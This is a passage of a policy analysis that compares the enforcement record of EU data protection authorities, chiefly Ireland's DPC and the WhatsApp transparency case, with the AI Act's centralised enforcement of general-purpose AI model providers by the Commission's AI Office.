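# What the enforcement record of European data protection authorities predicts for frontier AI oversight

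## How the GDPR and the AI Act are enforced

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Each member state has an independent data protection authority, which investigates breaches and can fine the firms responsible. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. One part covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of tasks and underlie many AI systems, including products made by other companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office.

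*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act's enforcement system as a hybrid. National authorities police most AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. GDPR enforcement, by contrast, is in principle decentralised. Eight years of GDPR enforcement against large technology firms have produced a long public record of cases that lasted years, too few specialists and fines still in court. The AI Office could not impose fines before 2 August 2026, so predictions of its performance must rely largely on older regimes. Several of the firms in the GDPR record now also build AI models.

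### A cross-border complaint under the GDPR

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a firm active in several EU countries deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Suppose a woman in Vienna believes that a social network is using her data unlawfully, and the network runs its European business from Dublin. She can complain in German to the Austrian authority, which remains her contact until the case ends. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to the Irish one, which leads the investigation as the lead authority. Austria's becomes a concerned authority, as does the authority of any other country whose residents the firm's conduct affects, which for a network with users in every member state means all of them.

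The lead authority then investigates, shares its findings with the others and writes a draft decision, according to *How does cross-border cooperation work under the GDPR?* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which all the national authorities sit. The concerned authorities can send information and press for action, but the lead authority largely controls the scope and pace of the inquiry. The original GDPR set no fixed deadline for this stage.

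Article 60 of the GDPR requires the lead and concerned authorities to work together "in an endeavour to reach consensus", and any concerned authority can file a "relevant and reasoned" objection to the lead authority's draft. Under the procedure described by the EDPB (2020), if the lead authority accepts the objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object again. If it rejects the objection and neither side changes its position, it must refer the dispute to the Board.

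The Board decides under Article 65, normally within a month and by a two-thirds majority. A complex case can take a second month. If the members still cannot agree, they decide by simple majority within two further weeks, and the chair's vote breaks a tie, as the EDPB explains. The decision binds the lead authority. The Board settles the points in dispute using the lead authority's file rather than investigating the firm afresh, so if the lead authority never examined a question, that omission is hard to correct at this stage.

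The Board first used the procedure in November 2020, in an Irish case against Twitter. Digital Watch reported in *After EDPB decision, Twitter could face first GDPR fine within weeks* that Ireland's authority then had up to one month to issue its final decision. In the Viennese woman's case, the Irish authority would also issue any fine, and the network could challenge it before an Irish court. If the authorities rejected her complaint, the Austrian authority would issue the rejection so that she could contest it in Austria.

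The time limits apply to the middle steps of this sequence. Authorities have weeks to object and a month or two to settle a dispute, but the investigation beforehand and the court case afterward can take much longer. When a case has lasted for years, the delay is probably in one of those two stages.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

Providers of general-purpose AI models have four duties under *Article 53* of the AI Act. They must document how they trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect opt-outs by rights holders. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The first two duties do not apply to open-source models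 whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, unless the model belongs to the most capable class.

The act's term for a member of that class is a model with systemic risk. A model enters it by crossing a capability threshold or because the Commission designates it. In its questions and answers on the subject, the European Commission gives the criteria for designation, among them the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. Under *Article 55*, as the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the provider of such a model has four further duties:

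- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

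All these duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. A company in San Francisco therefore can't change who supervises it by choosing a particular member state for its European headquarters, whereas under the GDPR that choice determines which authority runs its cases.

Providers of models placed on the market from 2 August 2025 onwards have had to comply with their duties under the AI Act since that date, but the Commission could not compel or fine them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That law postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change when enforcement against model providers starts, as lawyers at Wilson Sonsini note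 on the WSGR Data Advisor blog. The grace period for older models matters less with every release, because new models must comply as soon as they are placed on the market.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is worded in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright cover duties that all providers have, and the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers with systemic-risk models.

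A provider that follows the code of practice can cite it as evidence of compliance. Providers that don't follow it have the same duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. Under Article 53, only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of conformity, so a signatory to the code can still be found in breach. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

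About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's September 2026 list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls Meta the most prominent absentee and notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, firms outside the code can expect more numerous and more detailed requests for information.

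Many GDPR disputes are about what a general principle requires of a particular business, and firms have spent years contesting the regulators' answers. With firms that signed the code, the AI Office can start from a detailed text they accepted before any dispute arose. It doesn't have this advantage with Meta, which did not sign.

### The Commission's powers, from questions to withdrawal

*Article 88* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities may ask the Commission to act but have no vote on the outcome. The European AI Board has one representative per member state, and Marcelin describes its tasks as advisory and coordinating, so it is not equivalent to the EDPB. No other body can make a binding objection to a fine the Commission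 drafts.

The AI Act's enforcement process for model providers removes a stage of argument between regulators, but also a safeguard. Under the GDPR, other authorities have used the European Data Protection Board to make the Irish regulator's decisions against Meta harsher. If the European Commission is too lenient with a model provider, no other regulator can overrule it.

The AI Act also handles complaints differently from the GDPR. A downstream provider, meaning a company that builds products on someone else's model, may report that model's provider through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The form for members of the public, described in the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the model providers' duties. The woman in Vienna could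 therefore complain about certain AI products that the AI Office supervises, but not about a developer skipping safety tests on the underlying model. People who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks under Article 90. The AI Office is thus unlikely to face as many individual complaints as data protection authorities do, and it also escapes the pressure that a persistent complainant can put on a slow regulator.

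In practice, the AI Office starts with technical compliance dialogues with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as a "first tool of choice". It keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Those powers are roughly ordered by severity, but the Commission can skip steps.

The lowest step in enforcement is a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

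If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. *Article 92* of the AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which set out the detailed rules in July 2026, adds that access may extend to the model's weights and the computers that host it, and may match whatever the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. These powers mean the Commission need not rely on a developer's own account of its model, provided it has people able to use such access.

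Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

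Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with 4% of turnover for the gravest breaches of the GDPR. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* applies this cap to four kinds of intentional or negligent conduct: breaking the act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing a corrective measure and denying access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for the information and access violations, but the official text does not include one.

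Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 94 gives providers further procedural rights taken from EU product law, according to the recital reprinted in *Article 94* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, it must impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day the conduct stopped. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting any time the decision spends before the Court. Within that limit, the rules set no deadline for closing a case, so a case against a model provider could also last for years.

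Since the July 2026 amendment, the AI Office has supervised not only models but also many AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, along with systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, when a national authority submits a reasoned suspicion about one of these systems, the AI Office must reply within four months that it will act, or explain why it will not. The same officials may therefore have to divide their time between frontier models and a growing number of products.

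### Predicting one regime from the other

To predict how the AI Office will perform from the GDPR's failures, we need to identify the cause of each failure and check whether the AI Office shares it. A failure may recur if its cause remains, but should not if the cause is absent, unless something else can produce it. If the AI Act's design removes only part of the cause, the failure changes form.

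GDPR cases are concentrated in Ireland because many large firms have their main EU establishment there and the one-stop-shop sends their cases to the Irish authority. The AI Act has no such rule for model providers, so this particular bottleneck cannot return. But a backlog can form just as easily in Brussels if the AI Office has more work than its staff can handle. Christoph argues both that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed the GDPR and that the AI Office is short of staff for its mandate. Litigation is also likely to persist, because rich firms contest large fines when the law allows it and the sums justify the legal fees, and the AI Act changes neither condition.

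The causes of an enforcement outcome are often hard to isolate. A four-year investigation may reflect a shortage of engineers, a cautious regulator, an awkward procedure or a firm that fought over every document, and an outsider can seldom tell how much each contributed. When several causes are plausible, the case supports only a weak prediction about AI oversight.

The evidence is also thin, though the size of the fines can hide this. It comes from one law, and only a few cases under the GDPR resemble a dispute with a frontier AI developer. Ireland led many of those, so it is easy to mistake one authority's habits for a feature of European enforcement. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is also short, but it provides a partial check because the AI Office is part of the Commission. Christoph considers it the closest precedent for the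 AI Office.

The GDPR covers a very large number of organisations, while the AI Office supervises perhaps a few dozen model providers, only a handful of which have systemic-risk models. Its officials can get to know each provider well, which no data protection authority could do with every organisation it supervises. They will also depend on these few companies for most of what they know about the technology, and a long dispute with one would involve a large part of the industry. GDPR averages, such as the length of a typical case or the share of complaints that end in a fine, are therefore weak evidence of how the AI Office will enforce the Act. A cause that recurs in several large GDPR cases is better evidence, provided it also applies to the AI Office.

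## The Irish Data Protection Commission as lead regulator of large technology firms

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the cross-border privacy cases against Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok because all five have their main EU establishment in Ireland. Most of these firms set up there before the GDPR applied, drawn by low corporate tax, the English language and a legal system that American lawyers find easy to work with. The GDPR then tied supervision to the country where a firm makes its EU decisions about personal data, wherever its users live. Ireland, with little more than 1% of the EU's population, thus became the lead privacy regulator for much of the continent's social media, search and smartphone use.

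The other large firms are spread across several countries. Luxembourg leads for Amazon and PayPal, the Netherlands for Netflix and Uber, and Sweden for Spotify, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *5 years* (2023). The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the DPC received 2,189 cross-border complaints from the start of the GDPR to the end of 2025 and was the lead authority for 1,927 of them. About two-thirds of those it led came from people who had complained to another country's authority. In the DPC's statistics up to April 2023, ten companies accounted for 87% of the complaints it led, and the Meta company that runs Facebook and Instagram alone accounted for 34%.

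### Unresolved cases and overruled decisions

The best-known figures on the Irish record come from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation that campaigns for reform of the DPC. According to its report *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021), 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The GDPR was then little more than three years old, and recently opened cases would count as unresolved however well the DPC was working. But ICCL's more specific complaint was that Ireland was not delivering draft decisions. The other authorities cannot raise objections until the lead authority circulates a draft, so a missing draft delays them all.

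By contrast, the DPC reported that by 30 April 2023 it had concluded 975 of the 1,293 valid cross-border complaints it led, or 75%, including 92% of those from 2018. Both sets of figures can be right, because the DPC's total counts one person's unanswered request for their data the same as a complaint about the legal basis of Meta's whole advertising business. An authority can therefore close hundreds of complaints while the cases that affect most users stay open.

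The Data Protection Commission's completion rate has risen, but so has its backlog. By the end of 2025 it had concluded 79% of the complaints it led, but 408 were still open, compared with 318 in April 2023. During 2025 it took in 315 such complaints and concluded 208. It also had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year. Of the seven final decisions it issued in cross-border cases in 2025, two found no infringement, four ended in a reprimand, and only one, against TikTok over transfers of user data to China, led to a fine.

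ICCL's other famous figure is that the European Data Protection Board overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide investigations, or six out of eight. ICCL took five of these decisions from the Board's public register and added three from January 2023 that the register did not yet include. It says the share would have been 88% without those three, which can't be right, because a share of five decisions must be a multiple of 20%.

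The Data Protection Commission objects to the register itself, because some authorities do not let the Board publish their decisions and because the register was out of date. It contained only 55 of the 221 Irish cases that had been through the cooperation procedure. The DPC does not name ICCL, but the objection applies to ICCL's method. The gap probably affects ICCL's 75% figure less than its size suggests, because most of the missing cases must be settlements, which ICCL had left out. By April 2023 the DPC had sent its peers 21 draft decisions that were not settlements. If all 21 had become final, six overrulings would amount to 29%. Even that would be far above the rate elsewhere, since ICCL found that the Board had overruled only one other country, in a single case.

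Ireland handles the cases most likely to attract objections. Every authority can object to a draft about a Europe-wide social network, whereas a case about a regional retailer may involve only two authorities. A high rate of overruling is therefore weak evidence that Irish officials apply the law less well than others. The direction of the overrulings is more informative, because by ICCL's account the other authorities were demanding tougher action. For example, the DPC accepted in its drafts that Meta could rely on its contract with Facebook and Instagram users to process their data for personalised advertising, and the Board rejected that view. The DPC reached its 2025 TikTok decision by consensus with the other authorities, so the disagreement may have narrowed since.

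### Amicable resolution

Most complaints never reach a draft decision on whether the firm broke the law. Irish law allows the DPC to arrange an amicable resolution if it thinks the two sides are reasonably likely to agree within a reasonable time. The DPC considers this first for every valid cross-border complaint. It questions the firm about the complaint, tests the answers and proposes an outcome to the complainant. A complainant who refuses the proposal is entitled to a decision on whether the firm infringed the GDPR.

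Amicable resolution accounted for 83% of the cross-border complaints the DPC had concluded by April 2023, according to its own statistics. ICCL reported the 83% as a share of complaints received, but the roughly 810 settlements were 63% of that total. Another 15% of concluded complaints ended because the complainant stopped pursuing them, and about 2% had other outcomes. In 2025 the DPC notified its peers of 163 amicable resolutions, equal to 78% of the complaints it concluded that year.

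Settlement often suits the person who complained. Suppose a man in Lyon asks a social network to delete his data and gets no reply. The DPC contacts the network, which then deletes the data, and he avoids waiting years for a ruling. But nobody has established whether the network routinely ignores such requests, and the next person it ignores has to file a new complaint. ICCL argues that settling with repeat offenders, or over matters likely to affect many people, contravenes the Board's guidelines. The DPC says it follows the guidelines and regards settlement as a quicker and cheaper way to help individuals.

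The DPC's statistics also cover 102 complaints that it had passed to lead authorities in other countries, excluding the British one. Those authorities had concluded 49% of them, well below Ireland's 75%, but they had taken 15 of the 50 concluded complaints through the formal cooperation procedure and upheld ten of those. Ireland closed complaints faster but was much less likely to rule on them. Fifty complaints is a small sample, and they concerned different companies, including airlines and payment firms. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that Ireland's reliance on settlement was partly a choice, not just a result of the one-stop-shop.

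The AI Office also begins with informal dialogue, but its settlements over the AI systems it supervises have more force than Irish ones. Under Article 75b, which the 2026 Digital Omnibus added to the act, the AI Office can make a company's commitments binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them or supplied misleading information. Article 75c allows it to fine a company for breaking its commitments. The AI Office must also publish the decision with the company's name, so even a weak settlement would be public.

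### Why the Irish record looks as it does

Critics often point to Ireland's financial interest in the firms it regulates. Multinationals pay a large share of Irish corporation tax, which gives the government a reason to prefer a mild regulator. The Board's pattern of overruling the DPC is consistent with this explanation. The €4.04 billion in fines that the DPC has imposed since May 2018 is less consistent with it, although the Board pushed some of those fines upward.

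The DPC has also been slow in purely Irish cases, which involve neither a multinational nor a foreign authority. In October 2019 it opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. Its investigators finished their reports in March 2021, but it did not send the health service a draft decision until December 2025. The University of Limerick reported a series of data breaches between late 2018 and early 2020 and received its decision in December 2025. Ireland's economic interests and the cooperation rules cannot directly explain these delays. They might do so indirectly, if the multinationals' cases took up staff who would otherwise have finished the Irish ones.

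The remaining explanations are capacity and Irish procedure. In 2021 ICCL listed underfunding among the problems of Europe's data protection authorities. In 2023 it wrote that lack of funding did not appear to be the primary cause, since the Irish budget was by then among the five largest. But a ranking by budget does not account for workload, and no other authority is lead regulator for all five of Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok.

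Irish procedure gives a company several chances to respond. In a large inquiry, the DPC may send the company a statement of issues and later a preliminary draft decision, and the company can comment on each before other authorities see a formal draft. In 2025 the DPC issued 92 provisional decisions and invited submissions on its proposed findings each time. These steps protect the company's right to be heard and make a successful appeal less likely, but they also give a well-funded legal department many chances to delay the case.

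The cooperation rules add further delay, mainly to individual complaints. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has to write to a complainant abroad through that person's national authority, which translates the letters in both directions. One exchange takes at least three months, and an attempt at settlement may need three or four exchanges, so correspondence alone can take a year even for a simple complaint. The DPC also puts some complaints on hold while it investigates the wider practice behind them. In April 2023, 22% of its open cross-border complaints were tied to an inquiry.

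The Commission's delays and its leniency probably have different causes. Hospital and university cases are also delayed, so the delays have more to do with capacity and procedure than with any wish to protect multinationals. Ireland's interest as host state is a plausible cause of the leniency in cases where other authorities wanted a harsher result. This is unproven, because a regulator that sincerely read the GDPR more narrowly than its peers would have produced much the same record.

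### What the other authorities could do

Once a lead authority asserts its role under the GDPR, other authorities can intervene before it delivers a draft decision only in exceptional cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the limits of these exceptions in *Facebook Belgium* (C-645/19) in June 2021. ICCL's 2023 statement that no other authority can intervene before the draft decision omits them.

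The case began in 2015, before the GDPR applied. Belgium's privacy regulator sued Facebook in a Brussels court for tracking people across other websites with cookies and embedded "like" buttons, including people without Facebook accounts. Once the GDPR came into force, Facebook argued that only the Irish authority could pursue the matter. A Belgian appeal court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

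The Court held that the lead authority is generally the one competent to act, and that other authorities may act only by exception. Another authority may take a company to court over cross-border processing only where the GDPR gives it the power to act and it follows the cooperation procedures. It has that power in emergencies and in local cases, which concern only an establishment in its own country or substantially affect people only there. The Court also held that a lead authority must cooperate sincerely with the others and cannot ignore their views. If it fails to answer a formal request for assistance, the authority that asked may take provisional measures on its own territory.

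The local exception is of little use against a social network that treats its users alike in every country. The urgency procedure in Article 66 has more potential because, in exceptional circumstances, it lets a concerned authority impose measures in its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. The concerned authority can then ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board adopts within two weeks by simple majority.

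Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, used this procedure against Meta in 2023. The Board had already rejected Meta's reliance on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising, and the Norwegian authority considered Meta still in breach. In July it banned such advertising in Norway for three months from 4 August, unless users consented. When Meta continued, the authority imposed a penalty of one million kroner a day, and an Oslo court refused to suspend the order. Norway then asked the Board for a permanent measure covering the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In late October the Board instructed the DPC to impose one within two weeks, and the DPC did so on 10 November.

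The sequence took less than four months, which is very quick for GDPR enforcement. But Norway had an unusual advantage, because the legal argument was already over and only compliance was in dispute. The Hamburg authority was less successful in 2021, when it banned Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes and asked the Board to extend the ban across Europe. The Board declined because it did not find the matter urgent, and asked Ireland to investigate instead. An impatient authority can therefore speed up enforcement when the infringement is already clear, but it can't easily take over an investigation that the lead authority has neglected.

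### The AI Office's exclusive competence

Critics allege that the Irish government's interest in the companies based there has made enforcement lenient. The AI Act removes that possible cause by giving supervision of AI models to the European Commission's AI Office rather than to a member state. But the Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most leading developers are based, and also promotes Europe's own AI industry. Either role could give it a reason to go easy on a particular provider. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission.

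The exclusivity also rules out the routes that Norway and Belgium tried. Article 88, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, has no equivalent of the urgency procedure. A national authority that believes a provider has skipped safety tests on its model cannot order the provider to do anything under these rules, even for three months and only on its own territory.

The earlier text of Article 75, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" an AI system whose provider had also built the underlying model, but did not call those powers exclusive. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for supervision and enforcement of these systems. It extended this to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group, so a firm cannot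 leave the AI Office's remit by putting its chatbot in a separate subsidiary. The AI Office also supervises any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever built the model. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

Four exceptions limit the rule for systems whose maker also built the model. National authorities keep:

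- systems related to products under EU product safety law;
- systems used in critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems used in the administration of justice.

National authorities supervise most businesses that use someone else's AI system. If a company in Vienna screens job applicants with a large developer's AI system, the Austrian authority can investigate how the company uses it, but only the AI Office can investigate the developer under the AI Act.

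Centralisation does not guarantee that officials in Brussels can share information between cases. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's regulation, enforcers may use information obtained under the AI Act in a Digital Services Act case, or vice versa, only if the company agrees, which a company under investigation has little reason to do.

### Requests and alerts in place of objections

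Several mechanisms partly replace the review by other national authorities that the GDPR provides. For example, a national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request about an AI system. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules at issue. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of it and, if it opens a case, keep the authority informed of major developments. But the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act, which is longer than Norway took to get from its first order against Meta to a Europe-wide ban.

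Requests about models are weaker still, because a national authority may make one only where necessary and proportionate to help with its own tasks, and Article 88 sets no deadline for an answer. National authorities can also propose joint investigations with the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, but that page covers their powers over AI systems rather than models. They cannot appeal to the European AI Board, which is only advisory.

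The qualified alert is the more original mechanism. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Scientific Panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to.

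The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members of the panel start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. To get information from a provider, the member in charge of the task needs the support of a third of the panel and must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate.

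The panel depends on the European Commission, the body it is meant to prompt to act. The Commission appoints its members for two-year terms and may dismiss those who no longer meet the rules on independence or confidentiality. The AI Office helps to run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement for its rules of procedure. The regulation provides pay for work that the AI Office has requested, so experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid. Most members have careers elsewhere and little to lose by annoying the Commission, so these ties need not make the panel timid. But its thirty-one members are busy academics, and by the time they agree that a particular model is dangerous, a newer one may have replaced it.

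Qualified alerts have an advantage over objections under the GDPR. A concerned authority has to wait for the lead authority's draft, which may take years, but the panel can raise an alert before any investigation begins. The panel is also more likely than a privacy regulator to notice a technical danger. However, if the AI Office investigates and then settles for too little, the panel can complain again but cannot change the decision.

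Data protection authorities also keep their own powers over AI developers under the GDPR. The Digital Omnibus confirms that bodies protecting fundamental rights can still demand information directly from companies where other laws allow it. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train its Grok models, and it did not need the AI Office's permission to do so. Privacy law can provide a second check on how a developer obtains and uses personal data, but it is much less useful for preventing a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

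### The proposal for a central data protection authority

Some legal scholars want to centralise privacy enforcement as well, at least for the largest cases. Under their proposal, a central EU authority would take over cases that threaten the rights of people across the Union, and national authorities would keep the rest. A case could qualify if it affected three-quarters of the member states, for example, or ten million users in at least six of them. The central authority could also take on smaller cases that seemed especially risky and hand back large but routine ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, argued for a pan-European model at a conference in June 2022.

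Merger control is a precedent for a central privacy authority. Companies of European importance generally need the Commission's approval to merge, whichever country they are based in. A central privacy authority would likewise make a firm's choice of headquarters irrelevant and give users in every country the same enforcement. It would also relieve the national authority in the country where the industry is based. For example, the DPC might have decided the Tullamore hospital case sooner if it had not also been regulating Meta.

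The boldest argument for the proposal is constitutional. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to control compliance with data protection rules. Supporters argue that if the one-stop-shop cannot provide effective control in the largest cases, the EU has a duty to centralise them. The premise that it cannot is weak, because the Irish record shows that the system has often worked badly, but not that every decentralised version must fail. Norway, for example, obtained a Europe-wide ban within the existing rules. EU legislators chose the more modest remedy of common procedural rules, which leave the lead authority in charge.

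A central authority also faces a legal obstacle, because the Court of Justice has long limited how much discretion the EU can delegate to agencies that its treaties do not mention. Supporters answer that the limit should not apply because the treaties expressly call for independent data protection authorities. That reading is reasonable, but companies facing large fines would certainly challenge it in court. They could also contest the flexible dividing line, because it would let the central authority largely decide the extent of its own jurisdiction.

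Centralisation would also do little to reduce delays caused by cautious procedure or a shortage of staff. The purely Irish cases suggest that such delays are a large part of the problem. A backlog in Brussels would affect every country at once.

The AI Office already has the central, exclusive role that the proposal would create for privacy. But it is part of the Commission, which the proposal's supporters rule out as the central privacy enforcer because it is not independent enough. They could therefore welcome a single supervisor under the AI Act and still object to its being part of the Commission. Today the Board can overrule Ireland when its draft decision is too lenient. The proposal includes no equivalent check on a central privacy authority, and would need one to avoid repeating the AI Act's omission.

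## The WhatsApp transparency case, 2018 to 2026

In July 2021 the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in a case about how WhatsApp explains its use of personal data. The DPC had proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and after the Board's decision it imposed €225 million. WhatsApp went to court, but by February 2026, more than seven years after the inquiry opened, no court had ruled on whether the company had broken the law. The regulators and courts published the date of nearly every step, so we can estimate how much of the delay came from involving many authorities.

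### Two years to a draft decision

The DPC opened its inquiry on 10 December 2018. WhatsApp users and people who had never used the service had complained that the company was not open about what it did with their data, and the German federal authority had asked the DPC for assistance. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), the DPC ran the inquiry on its own initiative and handled the individual complaints separately.

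The inquiry concerned Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR, which require a company to tell people clearly why it processes their data and on what legal basis, even if it obtained the data from someone else. WhatsApp had data on many people who had never signed up, because its optional contact-finding feature read the address books on users' phones. It kept these non-users' numbers only briefly, but it converted each one into a code by lossy hashing, in which several numbers can produce the same code. It then stored the code with the phone number of the user who had the contact.

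In its draft, the DPC found that WhatsApp gave users 59% of the information the law required and gave non-users none. It estimated that the infringements affected users making up about 63% of the European Economic Area's population and non-users making up another 24%.

The DPC assigned the case first to an investigator and then to a separate decision-maker. The investigator sent WhatsApp a draft report in May 2019 and completed the final report on 9 September, nine months after the investigation began. The decision-maker sent WhatsApp a preliminary draft on the infringements in May 2020 and another on the penalties in August. The DPC combined the two drafts and sent the result to the other authorities on 24 December 2020.

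WhatsApp took 32, 46 and 42 days to reply to these documents, about four of the 24 and a half months. The investigation also involved exchanges with the company of unknown length, but the DPC probably had the file for most of the remaining time. The DPC took more than seven months from the formal start of the decision-making stage to produce its first preliminary draft. The company's right to be heard therefore explains less of the delay than the regulator's drafting does. The delay was long for a dispute whose main evidence, WhatsApp's privacy policy, was public.

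### The objections and the Board's decision

Eight authorities objected to the draft: the German federal authority, the authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and the authorities of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal. In April 2021 the DPC suggested compromises. Italy withdrew one objection, but no single proposal satisfied all the authorities. WhatsApp spent five weeks commenting on the material that the DPC planned to send to the Board, and the DPC referred the dispute on 3 June. The Board's members received the complete file on 14 June and decided on 28 July, after the chair extended the normal one-month deadline.

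The European Data Protection Board made five main changes to the findings and the order:

- WhatsApp had listed its "legitimate interests" in using data under broad headings such as promoting safety and security. The DPC thought users could understand this, but the Board found an infringement.
- The DPC had planned only to recommend that WhatsApp explain whether users had to provide their data and what would happen if they refused. The Board required a finding of infringement here too.
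- The DPC had treated the hashed codes as anonymous. The Board held that the codes, stored with users' phone numbers, were personal data, so the infringement towards non-users covered them as well.
- The Board accepted Italy's argument that failings this serious and widespread also breached the GDPR's general principle of transparency.
- WhatsApp would have three months to comply instead of six.

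On the first point, the Board agreed with the DPC's own investigator, whose proposed finding the DPC's decision-maker had rejected. Officials in Dublin had read the law differently from one another, so the disagreement was not simply between a lenient Ireland and its stricter neighbours.

Hungary and Italy argued that WhatsApp had broken the law intentionally, but the Board found no objective evidence of this. The German federal authority argued that WhatsApp had no lawful basis for processing the hashed data, and Hungary argued that the company collected more data than it needed. The Board could not decide either point because the DPC had investigated only transparency and its file did not contain enough evidence.

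### From €50 million to €225 million

Much of the dispute about the fine concerned how to calculate it. The DPC's draft identified three infringements but proposed a fine only for the most serious. The DPC read a GDPR provision on linked infringements as limiting the total to the fine for that one. It also treated WhatsApp's turnover as relevant only to the legal maximum. The German federal authority called the proposed fine "hardly noticeable for the undertaking" and calculated that it came to at most 11 cents per affected person.

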